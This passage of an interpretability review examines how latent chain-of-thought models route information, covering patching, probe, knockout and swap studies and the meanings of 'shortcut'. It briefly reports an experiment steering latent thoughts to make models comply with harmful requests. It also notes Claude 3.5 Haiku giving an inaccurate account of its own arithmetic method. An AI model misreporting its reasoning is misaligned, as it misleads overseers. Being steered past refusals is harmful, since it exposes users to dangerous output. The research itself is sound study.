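Early thoughts also have an advantage in patching because each thought supplies the input for the next. If the model recomputes everything after the patch, as is usual, a 35 restored at the first thought can spread to the other five, while a 35 restored at the fourth can spread only to the last two. Liang and Pan don't give this explanation, but it follows from how CODI produces its thoughts.

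[BoT] shows the opposite pattern. Changing it almost always changes the answer, yet [Ans] can do almost nothing with [BoT] alone. [BoT] must therefore affect the answer through the latent thoughts, which start from its last-layer vector. The number of layers may explain why [Ans] can't use [BoT] directly. The 35 appears at [BoT] only after the second layer, so [Ans] can't read it there until the third, which leaves a single feed-forward block for the last multiplication. The first thought has the 35 in its input from the start, so [Ans] can read it earlier. If this is right, feeding the vector back in helps even on a task this short, because three layers alone don't make the 35 available early enough.

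### How the final input reaches the answer position

In several of the model's six heads, [Ans] attends strongly to the final input. Liang and Pan show this in attention maps but don't count how many examples follow the pattern. Consistent with the maps, the probes decode the final input at [Ans] with about 85% accuracy, far above the roughly 7% possible from the answer alone. They also decode it almost perfectly at [EoT], but mostly fail to decode it from the latent thoughts.

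Liang and Pan then doubled the final input, turning the 9 into 18. Restoring the latent thoughts recovered 0% of the lost accuracy, while restoring [Ans] after the second layer recovered 100%. Since the third layer can still attend to the 18, full recovery suggests that [Ans] normally contains all the necessary information from the 9 before that layer.

However, it's unclear which layer this patch follows. The main text places it after the second layer, but the description of the probes numbers the same depths from zero. If the patching plot used that numbering, the patch would come after the last layer, where full recovery is guaranteed and so wouldn't be evidence about the route. The 0% result for the latent thoughts doesn't depend on the numbering.

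Neither result shows how the 9 gets to [Ans]. Because [EoT] has a nearly perfect copy of the 9, the 9 could reach [Ans] through [EoT]. That route would still bypass the latent thoughts, but the heads that attend from [Ans] to the final input might then do nothing useful.

The knockouts can test this. When the second latent thought was the only one of the eight positions left open, the model still got 97% of answers right, even though [Ans] couldn't read [EoT]. According to Liang and Pan's description of what [Ans] can attend to, it could then read only the token that names the task, the three inputs, the second thought and itself, and [Ans] starts with no information about the problem. The task token, the 7 and the 12 all come before the 9, so the causal mask keeps the 9 out of their vectors. The probes don't find the 9 in the second thought. By elimination, [Ans] must have read the 9 at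 the 9's own position. This is an inference from Liang and Pan's numbers that they don't make themselves.

The weakest step is ruling out the second thought. A linear probe can miss a number that the model stores in a more complicated form. The 0% recovery from patching is weaker evidence than it seems, because the direct route could override a spare copy of the 9 in the second thought, just as the earlier copies override a restored 35 in the fourth thought. With [EoT] blocked, [Ans] may also depend on the direct route more than usual, so the experiment may show what the model can do rather than what it normally does. But the high attention weights were measured in the intact model, which suggests that it uses the direct route anyway.

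The 3.8% result helps to show what [Ans] reads at the 9's position, which could in principle also hold the 35 or even the finished 16. [Ans] could still read that position when Liang and Pan blocked [BoT], the thoughts and [EoT]. If the position had held a usable 16, or a usable 35 along with the 9, accuracy should have stayed high. Instead, accuracy fell to roughly what a model could achieve by guessing from the final input alone, which would be right about 6% of the time if all bridge states were equally common. Disruption from blocking so many positions can't explain the drop, because blocking seven of the eight left accuracy as high as 97%. So the direct route appears to deliver an operand for the last step, with the rest of the calculation arriving through the latent thoughts.

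This still doesn't identify a final-input head. Liang and Pan report no ablation of an individual head, and no knockout of the single connection from [Ans] to the final input. Several heads show the attention pattern. They could all carry the same number, or one could carry it alone.

Blocking that connection alone might not show whether the model normally uses it, because [Ans] could read the copy at [EoT] instead. A better experiment would block [Ans] from attending to the final input and to [EoT], separately and together, then repeat the direct block one head at a time. If blocking the direct connection hurts accuracy while blocking [EoT] doesn't, the model normally needs the direct route. The earlier donor test could then confirm that the responsible head carries the 9 itself.

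### The same route with operations instead of numbers

Liang and Pan repeated the patching experiments on a task with no arithmetic, called finite-state function composition. The task has 50 states and eight fixed functions, each a lookup table that maps every state to a next state. A problem gives a starting state and a list of functions to apply in order. For example, a two-hop problem might start at state 7 and apply function 3, then function 5. The bridge state is the state after function 3.

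The model again kept the bridge state in its latent thoughts. In a version where most of the functions merge some states, Liang and Pan could already read the bridge state with the logit lens at the position of the first function. When they corrupted the first function, restoring latent thoughts recovered much of the lost accuracy. When they corrupted the last function, recovery was concentrated at [Ans].

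This task is useful because the final input names a function while the answer is a state, so a model that copied its last input to the output would always be wrong. A direct route for the last function therefore makes sense only if the model then applies that function to something. As before, patching shows that the information is at [Ans] but not which head moved it there.

### Readable thoughts in models that lack the mechanism

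Much of the research on latent thoughts faces a more general objection. A 35 might be just as easy to find in a model that can't reason through its thoughts, yet finding one in a thought is usually taken as a sign that the model does. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving latent-thought models proper controls.

Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on school math problems and, separately, on a logic task of following links through a graph. Two were the latent-thought models CODI and Coconut. One control kept Coconut's format and training stages but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned "pause tokens", so no thought could receive the previous thought's output as its input. Another control kept the feedback but disturbed the order of Coconut's training stages, drawing from a different stage 30% of the time.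 For comparison, they also examined a GPT-2 trained to write out its steps and an ordinary GPT-2 with no training on the task, and forced thought positions on both.

On the math problems, they applied the output layer at each thought position and counted a hit if this revealed an intermediate result from the written solution. The table gives the hit rate over all positions and the accuracy with and without the thoughts.

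| GPT-2 model | Hit rate | Accuracy | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed training order | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause tokens, no feedback | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Written steps | 28.2% | 41.9% | not applicable |
| No training on the task | 0.4% | 1.4% | not applicable |

The pause-token model had the most readable thoughts and the lowest accuracy of any model trained on the task. The average slightly understates how readable CODI's thoughts are, because its hit rate was between 70% and 75% at every other position and about 0.5% at the positions in between. Earlier work interpreted this alternation as a scratchpad, with the model storing a result at one position and computing at the next. But the model trained on written steps, which had never trained with latent thoughts, alternated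 too, with hit rates of 52%, 7%, 41% and 10% at the first four positions.

The results were even less consistent in Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta. CODI's regular alternation disappeared, and its hit rate was 30.2%, compared with 30.7% for the model with no training on the task. The version of Coconut with the disturbed training order had a hit rate of only 9.0%, yet it was the most accurate of the models with thought positions, at 51.7%.

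Attention was not much better evidence. In GPT-2, the model with no task training and the model trained with written steps both attended substantially to the thought positions that Aswal and colleagues made them process. A position can therefore receive high attention even if the model was never trained to use it.

Interventions gave more useful results. Removing the thoughts cut CODI's accuracy on math by 16 percentage points and Coconut's by 28. In another experiment, Aswal and colleagues replaced the problem with one that had a different answer, then restored all the thoughts from the original. This brought back the original output better than restoring any other part they tested, in CODI and both versions of Coconut. Restoring one thought at a time had a small effect.

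On the graph task, by contrast, removing the thoughts left CODI's accuracy at 80.0% and lowered Coconut's only from 98.0% to 97.8%. Even so, strongly amplifying certain directions in Coconut's thoughts changed its answers, so the thoughts could still affect the output. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree and depends on the task. They add that a model may reach the answer another way when its thoughts are missing, so good accuracy without them doesn't prove that the model didn't use them when they were present.

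### Zeroing and swapping thoughts

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, measured the effect of individual thoughts in CODI and Coconut, using three language models of up to four billion parameters. They set one of the six thoughts to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the answer changed. On math problems, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers, or more, depending on the step. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the rate was mostly below 10%. Answers generally changed more often with Coconut than with CODI, and less often in stronger models.

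Li and colleagues checked whether the results depended on zeroing by comparing it with five alternatives, including average vectors and random noise, in one of their CODI models. The size of the effect varied, but the pattern across steps was similar.

A change in only 10% or 20% of answers could greatly understate how much the model depends on its thoughts. In Liang and Pan's two-hop model, any one of the first four thoughts is enough for an accuracy of 80% or more, so blocking one of them would probably do little harm. Blocking them all, together with [BoT] and [EoT], is disastrous. When several thoughts hold the same number, an experiment that removes one at a time will make each of them look unimportant.

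Li and colleagues also stopped the models after each thought to see when they could first give the right answer. On the everyday-knowledge questions, the share of solved problems rose quickly and then leveled off, while on math it often kept rising up to the sixth thought. A problem counts as solved from the first thought after which the model gets it right, even if the model gets it wrong after a later one, so the curve can never fall. The curve shows that more thoughts give the model more chances to reach the answer, but it can't show that each thought improves on the last.

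They also zeroed one step and measured how much this changed the answer probabilities at each later step. When models wrote out their steps, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighboring steps. In latent-thought models, influence was much less local and often skipped several thoughts. So it isn't unusual that [Ans] in the two-hop model reads the first or second thought rather than the sixth. The result also means that six latent thoughts shouldn't be counted as six steps of a calculation.

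The most negative results come from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* They studied Coconut, not CODI, in four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. After fine-tuning the models on logic puzzles, they gave the models multiple-choice exam questions and swapped the thoughts between questions. They did the same with written steps.

| Model | Written steps, before and after swap | Latent thoughts, before and after swap |
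|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Swapping latent thoughts barely affected accuracy and changed 8% to 23% of answers, while swapping written steps changed 53% to 75%. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the models comply with harmful requests by shifting the vectors of either the written steps or the latent thoughts. Shifting written steps succeeded in up to 57.9% of cases, and shifting latent thoughts in fewer than 10%. The difference was large in the two LLaMA models but small in Qwen, where the rates were 11.9% for written steps and 9.6% for latent thoughts.

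They conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders and that the model probably reasons elsewhere. They also report that Coconut relies on misleading cues, such as some answer options being correct more often than others, or a passage that relates to the answer without stating it.

The swap results are convincing for these models and questions, but they don't easily generalize to others. Exam questions often test knowledge that a large model can recall without intermediate steps, and the fine-tuning used a different kind of problem. The comparison with written steps is also uneven, because written steps from another question may include that question's answer, which the model can then repeat. Liang and Pan got the opposite result with polynomial problems, where swapping the first latent thought between two problems changed 97.5% of answers. That task requires a bridge state, and a three-layer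 model has few other places to compute it.

### What the objections mean for the two-hop model

Aswal and colleagues cite Liang and Pan's study but don't repeat it, so nobody has compared the two-hop model with a pause-token version. Their results do weaken Liang and Pan's evidence from the logit lens, probes and attention maps. Liang and Pan could also read the intermediate states at the input positions of a three-layer model trained to answer five-hop problems with no written or latent steps, so a readable bridge state doesn't prove that a model needs latent thoughts.

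The interventions withstand the objections much better. Swapping an early thought usually makes the two-hop model give the other problem's answer, and blocking access to the thoughts, [BoT] and [EoT] stops it from solving the task. These are the kinds of causal tests that Aswal and colleagues ask for, and they show that this trained model uses a bridge state from its thoughts. Without a matched control, though, they don't show that the feedback between thoughts makes this possible. A pause-token model trained on the same problems would test that. If the explanation based on the number of layers is right, such a model should do worse on the last multiplication, because its thoughts wouldn't have the 35 in their input.

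The pause-token control may well have the direct route for the final input too. Darade and Thorat's digit-extraction model has no latent thoughts, yet it sends its last input straight to the output positions. If the control did the same, the route would not be evidence about latent reasoning in particular, but it would still be part of how the model solves the task.

Some later descriptions go further than the evidence. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, write that "final inputs can bypass computation through direct copy pathways". In the two-hop model, the final input bypasses the latent thoughts, but the model still has to multiply it by the bridge state at [Ans]. They also credit the finding to Li and colleagues, although it matches Liang and Pan's result.

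## When a direct route is a shortcut and when it is not

Duraipandian and colleagues also list "shortcut routing" among the features of latent reasoning, and Liang and Pan use the phrase for what they want to distinguish from step-by-step updates. Researchers use "shortcut" for at least four different things, although the word makes a direct route sound like a way of avoiding work. A model can have any one of the four without the others.

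### Four meanings of "shortcut"

In the literal sense, a shortcut is a short path through the network. The two-hop model has one, because the 9 goes to [Ans] without passing through the latent thoughts. The path alone doesn't show how the model uses the 9 at [Ans].

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" to mean a rule that works on familiar cases and fails on others. In one example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

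Such a heuristic is hard to detect because it gets both the training examples and new examples of the same kind right. Its answers differ from those of the intended rule only when conditions change. In the polynomial task, suppose every training problem had a bridge state of 1. The answer would then always be the final input plus one, and a model could learn to add one to the final input and ignore everything else. Given the inputs 7, 12, 9, it would answer 10 instead of 16.

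Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, mean something quite different: a solution that is exactly right but needs surprisingly few layers. They study tasks in which each input updates a running state, so the obvious method needs one layer per update. If a solution needs $D(T)$ layers for $T$ updates, they call it a shortcut when

$$\frac{D(T)}{T} \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty .$$

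Parity has a simple shortcut. One attention layer can attend equally to all the inputs, which gives the number of 1s, and a feed-forward block can then compute whether that number is odd. The model never has to update a running parity after each input. Cabannes and colleagues found that some small models did better on parity when they answered directly than when they wrote out their steps.

Counting doesn't work for the polynomial task, where the order of the inputs matters, but there is another exact shortcut. A model can merge two updates into one before it knows the state they apply to. In the running example, multiplying by 12 and adding 1, then multiplying by 9 and adding 1, gives

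$$(12s + 1) \cdot 9 + 1 = 108s + 10 \equiv 8s + 10 \pmod{50}.$$

With the starting value 7, this gives 66, which is 16 modulo 50. The answer is right, and the 35 never appears. On longer tasks, a model could merge neighboring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, processing all 32 inputs of a 31-hop task in five rounds.

Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can use this method on any task with a finite set of states, with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For many tasks, the depth doesn't have to grow at all. For example, two layers are enough to follow a marker that moves left or right along a track and stops at the ends. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some other tasks, such as tracking the order of five objects, can't be done at constant depth.

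Training can find such solutions. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every task, the best model from 20 training runs got more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, though training was often unstable.

In the fourth meaning, the model reaches the answer without some of the intermediate states. Merging the last two updates into $8s + 10$ is an example, since it leaves out the 35. Liang and Pan's partial rollouts may be another, because on tasks of four or more hops they could usually decode only the last one or two bridge states.

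However, a state that is missing from one place may still be part of the calculation. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained transformers to write out a running state, on examples with some states randomly left out. Just before the model wrote its next token, probes could find the next three states, with later states appearing in later layers. When the researchers suppressed the first of these, the probes could hardly find the second. So the model seems to work through a state internally even when it doesn't write it down.

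### Why one kind doesn't imply another

A short path doesn't imply any of the other three. For example, models with iteration heads, described below, read each input directly but still compute and write every state in order.

A model can also use a heuristic without skipping states or needing a direct route. For example, it could write out every state but update them with a multiplication table that is right only for numbers common in its training data. It would then fail on unfamiliar numbers.

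Exact parallel solutions don't have to skip intermediate states either. Liu and colleagues required their models to output the state after every input, so the successful ones produced all 100 states without computing them one at a time. A parallel solution could also finish before the first latent thought. The result could then reach [Ans] through the thoughts, and no input would need a direct route to [Ans].

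Finally, a model could merge updates in pairs and then apply the merged updates one after another. It would skip every other state and always give the right answer. But it would need half as many steps as there are updates, which is too many to count as a shortcut by Liu and colleagues' definition.

These kinds of shortcut can still occur together. Liu and colleagues' parity models became less accurate when the share of 1s differed from training and when sequences were longer. A model that counts the 1s but has learned which counts are odd only for familiar counts will fail on unusual ones. This partly learned version of an exact method is a heuristic. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state one step at a time, stayed perfectly accurate on the same tests.

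The meanings are easy to confuse. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) uses "latent shortcuts" for alternative routes, such as memorized patterns, that bypass the full algorithm. One example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. It partly used lookup-table features, including one for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits. That description was wrong, but this doesn't show that the method gives wrong answers on unfamiliar sums.

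### From a direct route to a missing calculation

The reasoning that leads from a final-input head to a shortcut can be written in three lines:

1. The answer position reads the final input directly.
2. So the final input skips the latent thoughts, which are the model's reasoning channel.
3. So the model does not reason step by step.

Duraipandian and colleagues' remark about bypassing computation is similar to this argument. The first line is well supported for the two-hop model, although the head responsible is unknown.

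Even if attention heads carry the 9 directly to the answer position, it may also pass through the thoughts. In the two-hop model, the thoughts do seem to lack the 9, but the evidence for this comes from probes and patching, not from the attention maps.

The real mistake is in the last line. It assumes that a step-by-step method must bring every input into the reasoning channel. But the last update is

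$$s_{n+1} = F(s_n, x_{n+1}),$$

and the bridge state $s_n$ depends only on the inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$. Nothing before the last update needs the final input. A person working through 7, 12, 9 on paper can calculate the 35 without looking at the 9, then look at the 9 and finish. In the same way, a model can build up the bridge state in its thoughts and fetch the final input when it needs it. The 9 then bypasses the thoughts but not the calculation.

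Liang and Pan's conclusions fit this reading. They describe the model as working step by step on two-hop and three-hop tasks, although it has the direct route on both.

Concluding that the model skips the calculation would require evidence that the answer doesn't depend properly on the earlier inputs. The state swap showed that it does in the two-hop model. A direct route from an early input would be more suspicious, because the thoughts would be unnecessary if [Ans] read the 7 and the 12 directly and could answer without them. But the knockouts showed that [Ans] needs the thoughts even though it can attend to all three inputs.

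### Iteration heads: a direct route at every step

Cabannes and colleagues' iteration heads are a counterexample to the three-line argument. Their models write out every state, so anyone can check the steps, yet each step depends on an attention head that reads an input directly.

They first worked out how a transformer with two layers, and one head in each, could do this. The sequence contains the inputs, an end-of-input mark and then the states. With the numbers from the running example, and without the task token at the start, it looks like this just before the model writes the answer:

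```
Position:   1    2    3    4       5    6
Token:      7    12   9    [EoI]   7    35
```

The model predicts the next token from position 6, which already holds the 35. It has to work out that it now needs the third input, fetch it and carry out the update:

1. The first attention head finds [EoI] and brings its position, 4, to position 6. The residual stream at position 6 also contains a code for its own position.
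2. The first feed-forward block works out which input comes next by subtracting: 6 − 4 + 1 = 3.
3. The second attention head looks for position 3 and brings back the 9.
4. The second feed-forward block combines the 9 with the 35, which is still in the residual stream, and gets 35 × 9 + 1 = 316, or 16 modulo 50.

One position earlier, the same circuit calculates 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, fetches the 12 and produces the 35. For $L$ inputs, the model writes state $s_t$ from position $L + t$, and the subtraction is always

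$$(L+t) - (L+1) + 1 = t .$$

So the last step works like the others. The head fetches the final input because the last update uses it, just as it fetched the 12 for the previous update. Only the second feed-forward block has to implement the state-update rule, since finding the right input doesn't depend on that rule.

The match with Liang and Pan's teacher is only approximate. In their layout, [Ans] comes between the 35 and the answer, so the position that makes the prediction doesn't initially contain the 35. Attention has to bring both numbers there, which is the same late fusion they describe in the student.

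Cabannes and colleagues then trained such models and found the predicted pattern. When a model wrote its states, the first head put nearly all its weight on [EoI], and the second attended to the inputs one at a time, in order. The blocking tests described earlier confirmed that these two connections are enough and that the model needs both, since blocking either one brought accuracy close to random guessing.

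A large drop in accuracy after blocking a final-input head would show that the model needs the final input, but any correct method needs it. The same drop would occur whether the model calculates every step or adds one to the last number.

Cabannes and colleagues found even more telling evidence with a copying task, in which the model writes out its inputs unchanged, so each new "state" is the current input and the previous state doesn't matter. They trained a model on this task, then retrained only its second feed-forward block on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The attention heads were unchanged and fetched the same inputs, but the model now combined each input with the previous state instead of copying it. We can't detect this difference from what the heads do, because it lies in the feed-forward block.

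The lack of a clean pattern wouldn't prove much either. Some models with small residual-stream vectors had trouble with the subtraction and learned a different solution. The first head stored each input together with the one before it, so the second head needed to attend only to every other position. Such a model still works step by step, but for some lengths it could get the final input from a neighboring position.

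Iteration heads occur in models with written steps, so they don't prove that a latent-thought model works the same way. But one counterexample is enough to show that a direct route doesn't imply a missing calculation. (The section on longer tasks looks at whether these heads carry over between lengths and tasks.)

### When the heads seem not to matter

The study by Zhang and colleagues at first seems to support a different conclusion. They trained GPT-2-style models to write out a running state with 60 possible values. In the hardest version, each state and each input is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and each update combines the two. They patched one attention head or feed-forward block at a time to find which parts of the model were responsible.

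Feed-forward blocks had by far the largest effects, while attention heads had little effect. The first feed-forward block mattered at the position of the current input, and the late ones mattered at the position of the previous state, where the model makes its prediction. Among the late blocks, the last one accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Zhang and colleagues assigned 90% of its neurons to particular resulting states, which suggests that the block carries out the update.

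The model still needs attention, because only attention can bring the previous state and the current input together. Zhang and colleagues found heads that carry the current input to the position of the previous state. Probes in the middle and later layers could identify the input there with more than 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to almost zero when the researchers blocked attention to the input's position.

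The two findings are compatible if several heads share the work, so that changing one head has little effect. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their larger models have many more heads than the two in Cabannes and colleagues' models, where no other head could replace a blocked one. They also found that, on longer sequences, the models collected information about the inputs at the separator between the inputs and the written states.

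The models also used the previous state. When Zhang and colleagues put a wrong state into the written steps, accuracy barely changed as long as the most recent state was right, but it fell to 1.7%, about what random guessing would give, when the most recent state was wrong. Each update therefore depended on the latest state and the current input, as a step-by-step method requires.

They also trained models on only some of the possible inputs and tested them on the full set. The models with written steps still got everything right. This makes it unlikely that the models relied on a pattern in the inputs alone, although Zhang and colleagues point out that the test can't rule out every shortcut.

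### Telling the three kinds of solution apart

Changing the inputs can expose a heuristic, but a step-by-step solution and an exact parallel one give the same answers to every problem, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, used a method that could help tell whether a direct route is a shortcut. They trained a GPT-2-style model on chains of additions and subtractions, without written steps. They then changed the early numbers, either changing an intermediate result or keeping it the same, and patched activations from the changed problem into the original run. When the intermediate result stayed the same, the effect of the patches faded after the step that computed that result. So the later steps depended on the result, not on how the model had reached it.

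The polynomial task allows the same test. The inputs 2, 17 also give a bridge state of 35, so 2, 17, 9 has the same answer as 7, 12, 9. A step-by-step model should hold the same 35 in both cases. A model that merges the last two updates would hold $8s + 10$ in one case and $3s + 10$ in the other, although both lead to 16.

The donor test described earlier can detect this difference. Suppose the head at [Ans] reads the final input's position from 2, 17, 9 while the rest of the model runs on 7, 12, 9. If that position supplies the 9, the 35 or a finished 16, the output stays at 16, because the two problems share all these numbers. If it supplies the merged update, the model applies $3s + 10$ to its own 7 and outputs 31. Liang and Pan don't report this test, but their knockout hints against a merged update. With the thoughts blocked, [Ans] could still read the 7 and the final input's position,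 so accuracy should have stayed high if that position held a usable merged update.

Trained language models do sometimes use parallel solutions. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements, without feeding written states back in. If a model handled one more update per layer, the number of states that probes could find would grow steadily with depth. If it merged neighboring updates, the number would roughly double with each layer. The results matched the pattern expected from merging, and the researchers found no evidence of step-by-step calculation. They caution that a model using either method must show the corresponding pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the model uses that method.

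Some of the models combined an exact method with a simpler cue. They first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the right order among the rest by merging. A model can therefore show signs of more than one kind of solution.

Lin and colleagues also trained a model on problems with their steps in random order, and it learned a heuristic, which seemed to be chaining the numbers together with their signs. This works for "a − 3" but not for "3 − a". On five-step problems in the normal order, the model's accuracy was 92% when no variable was subtracted and 20% when one was. Changing the form of a problem in this way exposes a heuristic that ordinary test problems might not reveal.

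Making the task longer is a weaker test, because a model can fail on longer tasks without using a heuristic. Lin and colleagues' step-by-step model, trained on problems of up to five steps, got 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems right. Zhang and colleagues' models also worked step by step, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond their training limit of 20 inputs. They got the whole sequence right 98.3% of the time with 21 inputs, 52.7% with 23 and 8.8% with 25.

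One possible reason is that transformers tend to learn separate solutions for different lengths, and *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) presents evidence of this. According to *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), applying the same layers repeatedly can help, while making an ordinary transformer larger doesn't bring comparable gains. Even with reused layers, accuracy approaches chance on much longer sequences.

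Success on longer tasks isn't conclusive either. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) finds that transformers which reuse their layers can give right answers at new lengths without recovering the intended intermediate states, especially when the task allows some information to be lost. The table therefore gives only rough expectations for longer tasks.

| Kind of solution | Earlier inputs change, final input stays the same | Only the final input changes | The task gets longer |
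|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | The answer changes correctly. If the last bridge state stays the same, so does everything calculated from it. | The answer changes correctly. All the bridge states stay the same. | The model needs one more update per input. Accuracy may fall beyond the training lengths. |
| Exact and parallel | The answer changes correctly. Merged updates may differ even if the last bridge state stays the same. | The answer changes correctly. Every merged update that includes the final input changes too. | The model needs few or no extra layers. A partly learned version may fail at new lengths. |
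| Heuristic | The answer changes only if the cue does. If the cue is the final input alone, the answer never changes. | The answer follows the cue and is right only when the cue happens to fit. | Accuracy holds up only if the cue still predicts the answer. |

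## Whether the head carries over to longer tasks

Liang and Pan found signs of the direct route in tasks of 2 to 31 hops. It would be easy to conclude that one head carries over from short tasks to long ones, but "carries over" could mean several things:

- Models trained separately for different task lengths each develop a similar head.
- Within one model, the same head serves every length in the training data.
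- The head still finds the final input in tasks longer than any in training.
- The head keeps its function when the model learns a different task.

Liang and Pan's results support only the claim about separately trained models. They could have tested whether the same head carries the final input at every length, but they don't report doing so.

### Similar heads in separately trained models

After the two-hop model, Liang and Pan trained models for 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 31 hops. [Ans] again attends strongly to the final input in attention maps for several of these tasks.

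Patching gave similar results. In the three-hop task, restoring [Ans] recovered the answer when the fourth input was corrupted, while restoring [EoT] worked best when the third was. On tasks of four or more hops, restoring certain latent thoughts generally recovered some accuracy when an earlier input was corrupted, and recovered more for later inputs. But when the final input was corrupted, restoring the thoughts recovered 0%, and only restoring [Ans] in the late layers recovered the answer.

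The evidence here is weaker than for two hops. Restoring [Ans] after the last layer always works, whatever route the information took. Liang and Pan report attention knockouts only for the two-hop task, so on longer tasks the final input might reach [Ans] through [EoT]. Patching also covers only solved problems, and the model trained on up to 32 inputs solved fewer than half, so the long problems it solved may not be typical.

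The pattern survives some changes to the task and the training. It looked the same when Liang and Pan added 3 or 4 instead of 1 at each update. In the 31-hop model, a specialized head still carried the final input to [Ans] after they removed CODI's matching term. This fits the earlier suggestion that the network learns the head in its role as teacher, because the teacher still had to fetch the final input. Removing the teacher's training as well would test that suggestion. When Liang and Pan did this, the late bridge states disappeared, but they don't report what happened to the head.

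They trained function composition models for up to nine hops but report patching results only for two and three. The three-hop result matches the two-hop one described earlier. For longer tasks, they report only which bridge states they can find with the logit lens, so the evidence for a direct route in function composition covers only two and three hops.

A head's number identifies it only within its own model, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their matrices, leaves the model's output unchanged. We can compare what heads do in a 3-hop model and a 31-hop model, but even heads that match perfectly aren't the same head. The phrase "the same head at every length" makes sense only within one model.

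### One head for every length

The 31-hop model was trained on every length from 1 to 32 inputs, so anyone who has it could compare its six heads across those lengths without further training.

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, used a measure that would suit this comparison. They mean-ablated the heads one at a time and recorded how much accuracy fell. The resulting table of losses shows which heads a task depends on. They used it to compare tasks, but it works equally well for lengths. If $\Delta_h(L)$ is the loss of accuracy on problems with $L$ inputs after ablating head $h$, the difference between two lengths is

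$$D(L, L') = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h=1}^{6} \left| \Delta_h(L) - \Delta_h(L') \right| .$$

A value near zero means that the same heads matter about equally at both lengths. A model that solves only a third of the long problems has less accuracy to lose on them, so dividing each loss by the accuracy before ablation would help correct for this. The comparison should also include attention weights and the donor test, since a head may matter at both lengths for different reasons.

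Iteration heads are a clear example of one head working at many lengths. Cabannes and colleagues trained models with one head per layer on all lengths from 1 to 32 together. In a model that uses the iteration-head circuit, only the second-layer head fetches the inputs, so it has to do so at every length. However, the model writes out its steps, and its second layer has no other head that could fetch the inputs. Liang and Pan's model has two heads in each layer and could use different ones for short and long tasks.

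Cabannes and colleagues also varied the models' width (the size of the residual-stream vector) and the longest training length, then used their peakiness score to check for the iteration-head pattern. The first-layer head almost always learned to find [EoI]. The exceptions were models trained only on very short sequences, and the researchers suspect these models may have used different circuits for different lengths. The second-layer head was less regular, especially in narrow models. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of width and length, so some of the variation may be chance.

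The narrow models also show that attention maps can mislead. In the variant described earlier, the second head attends only to every other position, because each position also stores the input before it. If tasks were lengthened one input at a time, such a head would alternate between attending to the final input and to the marker after it. The peakiness score for the final input would then alternate between high and low, even though the same head carried the right number every time.

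Several heads can also divide one function among them. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given number of words. Three heads in one layer tracked how much of the sentence remained. One head's output was strongest early in the sentence, another's in the middle and the third's just before the end. Heads that fetch the final input could divide the range of task lengths in a similar way. Each head would then look unnecessary at the lengths it doesn't cover.

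Averages can also hide changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked which heads copied a planted fact from a long text as a model wrote it out token by token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads did so at a typical step, but 238 did so at least once. The overlap between consecutive steps (the number of heads active at both, divided by the number active at either) was only 0.28 in this model and ranged from 0.28 to 0.51 across five models. Masking the heads active at each step did much more damage than masking a similar number of heads with the highest average scores.

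Some of this instability comes from the copying test for retrieval heads described earlier, because a small change in attention can make a head pass or fail. It's also unsurprising that masking heads while they are copying does the most harm. Still, the result is a reason to check for a final-input head on each problem instead of relying on a map averaged over problems of the same length.

### When the measurement changes with the size

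A comparison between sizes must also measure the same thing at each size. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, which studies a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. They gave it completed rows and had it predict $a \cdot b + c$ for new ones. With one test row, restoring only the missing value's position fully recovered the correct output. The other 264 positions had negligible effects at most. With 64 test rows, none of the 328 positions restored the output.

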